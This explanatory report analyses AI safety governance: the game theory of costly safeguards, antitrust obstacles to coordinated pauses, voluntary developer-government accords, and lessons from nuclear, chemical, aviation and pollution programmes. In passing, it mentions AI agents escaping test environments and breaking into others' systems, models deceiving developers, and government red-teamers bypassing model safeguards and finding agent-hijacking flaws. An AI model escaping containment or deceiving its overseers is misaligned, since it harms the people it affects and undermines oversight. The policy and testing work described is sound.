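Suppose two developers, each worth $400 billion, are about to release similar models. As in earlier examples, $1 billion of safeguards would halve a firm's 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, reducing the firm's own expected loss by $2 billion. But if only one firm buys safeguards, it releases its model later and loses $2 billion of business to the other. The table compares each outcome, in billions of dollars, with what happens if neither firm buys safeguards.

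| | B buys safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A buys safeguards | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
| A skips them | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B buys the safeguards, A makes $2 billion by skipping them and $1 billion by buying them. If B skips them, A breaks even by skipping them and loses $1 billion by buying them. So A skips them whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had bought the safeguards. The public loses more, because $2 billion of safeguards would have prevented $10 billion of expected harm.

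Only firms between the two break-even sizes found earlier, $200 billion and $600 billion, face this dilemma. Two $50 billion firms would each lose $0.75 billion if both were careful, so they wouldn't want a safety agreement if they cared only about money. Cooperation can remove the added pressure from competition, but it doesn't give firms a financial reason to prevent harm they will never pay for.

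Askell and colleagues give a general condition for when caution pays. Let p be the chance that the other firm is careful. A firm's payoff is a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it is careless while its rival is careful, and d if both are careless. It should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the numbers in the table, this is never true, however much the firms trust each other. Suppose they sign a contract under which a firm that cheats while the other keeps its word pays a $2 billion penalty. Cheating a rival that keeps its word then earns nothing, so once both are careful, neither gains by switching to cheating. But a firm that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too, so each will be careful only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep its word.

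Cooperation is harder with more firms. If four rivals are each 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is about 66%. If each is 80% likely, the chance falls to 41%, and the agreement fails if a single cheating firm would take just as much business from the careful firms.

Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a contract. If a firm that cheats today loses its rival's cooperation for good, it gains $2 billion once instead of $1 billion on every model. It should keep its word if it values a gain on the next model at least half as much as the same gain on this one. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, because a firm that got far enough ahead would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

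They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Law can affect all of them.

| Factor | What changes | A legal rule that could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Inspection rights, and penalties for lying about safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Subsidies for safety work, or permission to share its cost |
| Low exposure | b rises | Early notice that a rival has broken the agreement |
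| Low advantage | c falls | Fines, damages for breach, or a ban on releasing without safeguards |
| Shared downside | d falls | Liability, including liability for one another's accidents |

If an inspector quickly told the careful firm that its rival had gone ahead, the firm might lose $1.25 billion of business instead of $2 billion. With the contract in place, it would then need only a 20% chance that its rival would comply.

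A government fine for skipping the safeguards affects both the advantage and the downside. If a firm were certain to be fined more than $1 billion for skipping them, it would buy the safeguards whatever its rival did, so it wouldn't need to trust its rival. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of that amount.

Askell and colleagues admit that the model leaves out a lot. Firms can be careful to different degrees, cut corners without realizing it, and disagree about whether someone has broken the deal.

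### What Anthropic could do alone

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In terms of the table, it declined to be the only careful firm.

A few months later Anthropic offered to cooperate instead. In an essay quoted in Felstead (2026), *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". It argued that a pause by one firm "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to decide what to do. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

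In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the offer into a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check the company's safety practices. Under his plan, developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. Within a day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking for several weeks.

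In November Anthropic went further by itself and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

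The delay could cost Anthropic about $390 million in sales if the new model would raise sales by 5% and its release were held up for just as long. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic didn't stop its other research, and says the estimate is probably a little too low.

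Lifland's group expects more from another step, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The group estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay AI's takeover of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures come from a model of future progress with wide uncertainty, but the difference between one company's six-week delay and its benefit of a few days is large enough to take seriously.

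*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a different case for acting alone. It describes a "race to the top" in which good practices attract researchers and rivals copy them to compete for staff. Anthropic asks its new hires to tell the companies they rejected which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI's quick response on evaluators is some evidence of such a race. But giving evaluators desks and laptops probably costs a developer much less than delaying a model, and the model above predicts that rivals will copy cheap precautions first.

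The leader in a race also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei may be sincere, but a rival six months behind would still want to know whether the agreement would keep it behind.

### How antitrust law gets in the way

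Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court would assess step by step whether an agreement between rival developers to slow down violates it.

A court would first ask whether the firms had agreed to anything. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI reads the news and decides to do the same, there is no agreement, even if each hoped the other would delay. But an informal understanding is enough, and a plaintiff can try to prove one from meetings and public statements. According to Hetzscholdt's Substack post on *Buist v. Anthropic* (2026), someone sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after Altman's reply, over an alleged pact to slow development.

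If there is an agreement, the court decides what kind it is. Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, since the firms promise not to make or sell something. Courts sometimes make an exception for an unfamiliar arrangement, or for a product that couldn't exist without cooperation, such as league sports, where the teams have to agree on the rules of the game.

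Other agreements get the "rule of reason", under which the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Developers could try to defend a pause under this rule, but not necessarily on grounds of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

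The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a court can't excuse an agreement on the ground that competition is dangerous, and it did so without finding that the engineers were wrong about safety. Developers could still argue that joint testing produces better models, since that is a benefit to competition. They would have a much harder time arguing that the race has to stop. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the agreement addressed catastrophic harm to people outside the market, but few companies would want to be the test case. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit collects three times its damages, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the firms $3 billion.

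### Tests, incident reports and pauses

Rival developers can test each other's models with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects most work of this kind to be lawful under antitrust law's rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees that standard for research under a joint contract, and firms that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also show each firm what its rival was about to sell.

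The same caution applies to incident reports. A developer could tell its rivals how its agents escaped a test environment without mentioning prices, customers or release dates. Such reports could be very useful because, according to Amodei, milder versions of the Hugging Face attack have happened across the industry. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover reports of a model deceiving its developer or helping with a biological weapon.

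Developers already have a place to share such information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, funds safety research and runs an information-sharing agreement. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any startup. Antitrust fears have limited its work on distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. The Forum's director testified that members had talked cautiously about how to detect distillation by Chinese labs but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

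A joint pause is much riskier. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead analyzes. It works like this:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
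4. Researchers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the antitrust risk depends on what makes the firms stop.

| Version | Why a firm pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract among developers | It promised its rivals | High; a court might call it illegal per se |
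| Shared auditor | It promised an auditor that every firm has hired | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The law orders it to | None for obeying the law |

Of the first three versions, the voluntary one is the easiest to defend in court, but it is also the least effective because it leaves the payoffs in the two-firm example almost unchanged. A contract could add the $2 billion penalty that makes caution stable, but it would also give a prosecutor written proof of the agreement. With a shared auditor, no developer signs anything with a rival, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work, and a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between them.

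Some lawyers think developers exaggerate the antitrust risk of working together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for testing and incident reports. A firm that cites antitrust law for not sharing an incident may also have commercial reasons to withhold it.

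### Could safety become cover for a cartel?

In the two-firm example, each developer gains from mutual caution partly because neither loses business to the other. Members of an ordinary cartel want the same protection from competition. Developers that agreed to release fewer models could charge more for the ones they had, spend less on computing and perhaps set safety standards that a newcomer couldn't meet.

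Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei had asked in September for a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask both for more regulation and for permission to jointly limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

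Carmakers have given regulators good reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

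In both cases the companies were accused of holding back safety technology, so a sensible exemption would let firms agree on a minimum level of care but never on a maximum. That limit wouldn't be enough for a pause, which can raise prices even when the danger is real. An outsider should decide when a pause starts and ends, and it should end by a fixed date unless someone shows that the danger remains. Smaller developers should be able to join on the same terms.

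### Making cooperation legal

The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). In July 2026, the agencies were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

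Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally wouldn't challenge cooperation between firms that together had no more than 20% of a market, which wouldn't help the leading AI developers. In new guidelines, the agencies could say that they will judge joint testing and incident sharing under the rule of reason. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous enough that Congress passed the exemption a year later.

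Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. This would suit a shared auditor, since the firms could work out the rules before anyone needed them. It would be little use in an emergency, because a reply often takes months. The letter also doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

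Only Congress can provide firm protection. The 1993 research law does not protect agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow short, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a broader bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect developers that share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed risks, including help with weapons, theft by China and three other countries, and a serious loss of human control over AI.

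To prevent abuse, the bill would require a developer to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The developer would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop the delay. People who helped develop the idea and advised the sponsors wrote in Just Security that these conditions make abuse very unlikely. The conditions may also make the protection less useful. A delay that protects the public also protects the leading firm's market share, and a plaintiff will say that protecting that share was part of the purpose. Like the other pending bills, this one will lapse if it isn't passed before this Congress ends.

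An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful.

A law that ordered every developer to pause at a defined danger point would avoid most of these problems. Obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy, and a developer wouldn't have to trust its rivals to pause if the penalty was large enough. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. It also faces the same problems as permission rules, since someone must write the danger point into law and measure whether a model has reached it. That work would be easier if firms shared test results now.

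### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries tried to make their members safer without relying on the government alone. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, including engineers from other companies' plants, to inspect and grade every nuclear plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with the others.

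INPO also has the backing of powerful outside organizations. Askell and colleagues cite its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the program and punish operators. The industry's own insurer charges less for plants with good grades. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that management was to blame, and the company's top executives left.

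American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same period. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure worked better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

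The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, began in the United States in 1988, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to adopt principles on pollution and safety. At first the program had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored the principles.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. Companies with poor records may have joined to repair their reputations, so the study doesn't prove that the program made any company worse. But a member could benefit from the program's reputation while others did the work, the same temptation the careless developer faces in the table.

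Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later also found that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, but that it reduced accidents at members' plants. A plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. This suggests that a voluntary AI program would do more to prevent agents from damaging a developer's own systems than to prevent models from helping strangers make weapons.

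Nuclear operators could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can, because in 1979 most of them were local monopolies. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching one in California how to run a safer plant. Operators also knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and they shared the cost of large accidents through their insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an accident at one might send business to the other.

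The Frontier Model Forum is closer to Responsible Care in its early years than to INPO, because it has no power to inspect or punish its members. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the inspections. To match INPO, the Forum would also need a regulator that acts on bad inspection reports and insurers that raise premiums in response, and SpaceXAI would have to join.

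## What do voluntary agreements between developers and governments achieve?

Governments also make deals with developers without passing a law. The government gets to examine new models early and learn from the people who built them. In return, developers get, among other things, information they can't buy. Anthropic can't easily work out which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because the government keeps many of the answers secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, therefore tested Anthropic's models and helped it build a filter to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests.

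Some developers also get government contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Anthropic now earns nearly that much in a day, so contracts of this size give the largest firms little incentive to be cautious. These firms probably value a chance to shape the rules, or to avoid harsher ones, more than the money.

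### Why penalties make cooperation work

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite described a pyramid of steps a regulator can take to get firms to cooperate. At the base, where most regulation takes place, the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, brings criminal charges, suspends the firm's license and, at the top, revokes it. The regulator moves up only when a firm resists, and moves back down when the firm starts to cooperate.

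Ayres and Braithwaite argued that firms learn to hide their mistakes from a regulator that punishes every lapse and take advantage of one that never punishes. Steps between doing nothing and closing a company matter because a regulator that can only close a company will hardly ever do so, and the company knows that.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven American developers made eight promises to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the promises weren't binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September (Saenz, CNN, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*).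 Apple signed in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero for security means that outsiders had no way to check whether the company had kept its promise. The company may still have had good security but kept its defenses secret from thieves. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the leading developers already tested their models before 2023 and might have done most of what they promised even without an agreement.

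### Letting governments test the models

The promise to let outsiders test models became more specific in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let the institute examine major new models before and after release. According to the accounting firm EY, CAISI announced agreements with several leading developers in May 2026.

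These tests have found real problems. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the customer. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It would have been hard for a law to improve on that response, because OpenAI already had reason to fix flaws that could have hurt its customers. A harder case would be a test showing that a profitable model might help strangers build a weapon, if fixing the problem would take months.

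Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. It has no legal power to demand access to a model and doesn't decide whether a developer may release one. At a summit in November 2023, developers promised to cooperate with government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading ones had not given the institute access before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

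By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. It had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had attacked, but doing so was getting harder. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes of effort on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute's reports probably helped, though developers were also working on these safeguards themselves.

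The institute gets access to models largely because its staff are skilled enough to be useful to developers. A government with weaker testers would have less to offer them. Even a skilled institute can't require a developer to share a model.

### Thirty days before release

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues write in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before its public release. The order also created a clearinghouse to check software flaws that AI finds and manage the distribution of fixes to hospitals, banks and utilities. The law firm King & Spalding adds that officials must develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack.

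An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a consultant says the delay followed objections from industry and from David Sacks.

In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company to improve their security before they returned, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review now has to consider whether the government might impose similar controls if it refuses.

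Suppose a 30-day review held up a model that would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%. The delay would cost about $280 million in sales. An order that stopped all of the company's sales for two weeks would cost about $2.6 billion. Anthropic would therefore do better to cooperate if it thought that refusing carried more than an 11% chance of such an order. For a 90-day review, the chance would have to exceed 32%. (A review costs less if the company hands over the model while it is still finishing its own tests.)

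In August the administration and the leading developers met to settle how the reviews would work, and the White House kept the resulting framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were also unhappy. A firm that doesn't know the rules can't prepare for a review, and its larger competitors had been at the meeting.

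### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 promises but didn't sign this one. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

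1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
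4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise the antitrust problems that other agreements among rivals face.

The clause on hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments. The accord's other terms add little that is new. The Associated Press noted that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The third and fourth layers could still change practice at companies that had no outside auditor or no independent safety committee.

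The accord had no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on December 3. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
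| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

None of these deadlines has passed, so it is not yet known whether the companies will meet them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies don't have to publish the findings. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a loophole in the promise of outside auditors and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. In Gujarat, outside auditors passed most of the factories that broke the limit on particulates.

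### What happens if a company breaks its word?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid rises from persuasion at the base to severe sanctions at the top. Federal policy on these agreements has the base and something near the top, but little in between.

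| Step in the pyramid | What the federal government has for these agreements |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Testing agreements, the June order, the accord and task force meetings |
| Warning | No published procedure |
| Civil or criminal penalty | None for breaking the agreements themselves |
| Suspension | Export controls, as in June 2026 |
| Loss of license | Developers don't need a license |

This makes it hard for the government to deal with an ordinary breach. If a company hires its auditor three months late, officials can either complain or take a model that millions of people use off the market, and they will almost certainly choose to complain. Export controls also weren't written as a penalty for breaking the accord, and a company can't tell in advance what would trigger them.

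General law offers some ways to enforce voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and a public promise that the company never meant to keep may count as deception. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, but Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI. Investors could also sue if one of the five publicly traded signers misled them about its audits.

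The accord could also matter in lawsuits that don't seek to enforce it. If five developers hire serious auditors and the sixth doesn't, someone injured by the sixth firm's model can cite the other five's audits as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Reports to board committees could likewise help shareholders who bring a *Caremark* suit. A company can avoid much of this by wording its standards vaguely in January.

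### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has used voluntary cooperation for fifty years, alongside a regulator that can ground planes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington came down too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

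The FAA responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports.

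From the late 1990s, regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions worked together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studied past crashes, estimated which changes would prevent the most deaths, and got its members to adopt them, often without a new regulation. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but attributes part of the drop to newer planes and new rules. No one ran a comparison that could separate the team's contribution from other causes.

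The same closeness caused trouble at Southwest Airlines. In 2006 and 2007, Southwest flew 46 planes on almost 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. After the airline discovered the lapse, an FAA supervisor let it disclose the problem voluntarily, which would normally spare it a penalty, and the planes kept flying. After two FAA inspectors told Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

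An AI version could copy what worked by having developers report to a body that could not punish them. They would report agents that escaped tests and models that gave dangerous help, and the body would warn other developers without naming the source. Protection would have to depend on prompt reporting, and hiding an incident would need to carry a serious penalty. Otherwise a developer could do as Southwest did and use disclosure after the fact to escape punishment.

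AI developers have less reason than pilots to report hazards. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, and an airline can't fly without the FAA's permission. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers risks embarrassment by reporting it and, under current federal policy, gains little protection.

### Did 33/50 cut pollution?

The best-studied voluntary program may be one for toxic chemicals. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited thousands of companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 chemicals, such as benzene and lead. The targets were 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, which gave the program its name, 33/50. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA didn't punish companies that stayed out or missed the targets.

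The EPA reported a great success. The total fell from about 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to under 700 million in 1995, and reached the 50% target a year early. But the EPA measured from 1988, so it counted cuts companies had made before the program existed. It also counted cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the law was already phasing them out.

Economists have disagreed since about how much of the fall the program caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) compared chemical companies that joined with those that didn't, allowing for differences between the two groups, and found that joining reduced releases. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals and found no reduction from the program in several important industries, including the chemical industry. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded that the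 decline mostly continued an existing trend. But Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna (2012) matched similar plants and again found an effect, even without the two chemicals.

The disagreement arises because companies that were going to improve anyway are the most likely to sign up. The same problem affects the high scores on the 2023 AI promises. On balance, 33/50 probably caused some of the reduction, but much less than the EPA's totals suggest.

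Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) found that companies under closer government scrutiny were more likely to join, that regulators then inspected participants less often, and that participation reduced pollution. This fits the enforcement pyramid, since participants got fewer inspections from regulators that could already punish them. It also suggests a risk for AI if a government goes easier on developers that sign an accord without making sure they do what they agreed to.

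Researchers could study 33/50 only because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined the program. A comparable study of the September accord would need audit results or incident counts from companies that signed and companies that didn't, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### Speed now or law later?

Voluntary agreements are attractive mainly because they are quick to make and change. The six companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, while the Senate's talks on a safety bill were stalling. Officials can change an agreement at their next meeting if a new model makes it obsolete. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord's self-regulation "in many ways a positive step", though it thinks other questions remain open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint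 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Publishing the questions that the government uses to test for biological weapons would help developers train models to pass, and might help terrorists. These are reasons to keep the questions secret, but they don't justify keeping the public from knowing which models the government reviews, how long reviews take, or what happens when a model fails. The government could publish those rules without the questions, as it does with many security inspections.

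Critics fear that officials who depend on developers for access will go easy on them. The cut from 90 days to 30 looks like an example, although Trump may simply have agreed with industry about the race with China. To guard against this kind of capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the right to take a firm to court if the regulator wouldn't. The accord gives no outside group any of these. A safety organization with a security clearance could fill the role without seeing anything that has to stay secret from the public.

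The most serious objection to voluntary agreements is that they can delay laws. After the September meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier plans for AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. Meanwhile, companies have continued to make promises. By December 4, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had signed ten principles that a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

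Promises can also make later laws easier to impose. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, which was easier to demand because the leading firms had already written theirs. The signers of the September accord also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

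A voluntary agreement is worth having if it prevents more harm than it allows by delaying a better law. Suppose a good law is two years away and the agreement would prevent a fifth as much harm each year as the law would. The public benefits if the agreement delays the law by less than six months. If it delays the law by a year, the public gets three years of one-fifth protection, which prevents less harm than the year of full protection it loses.
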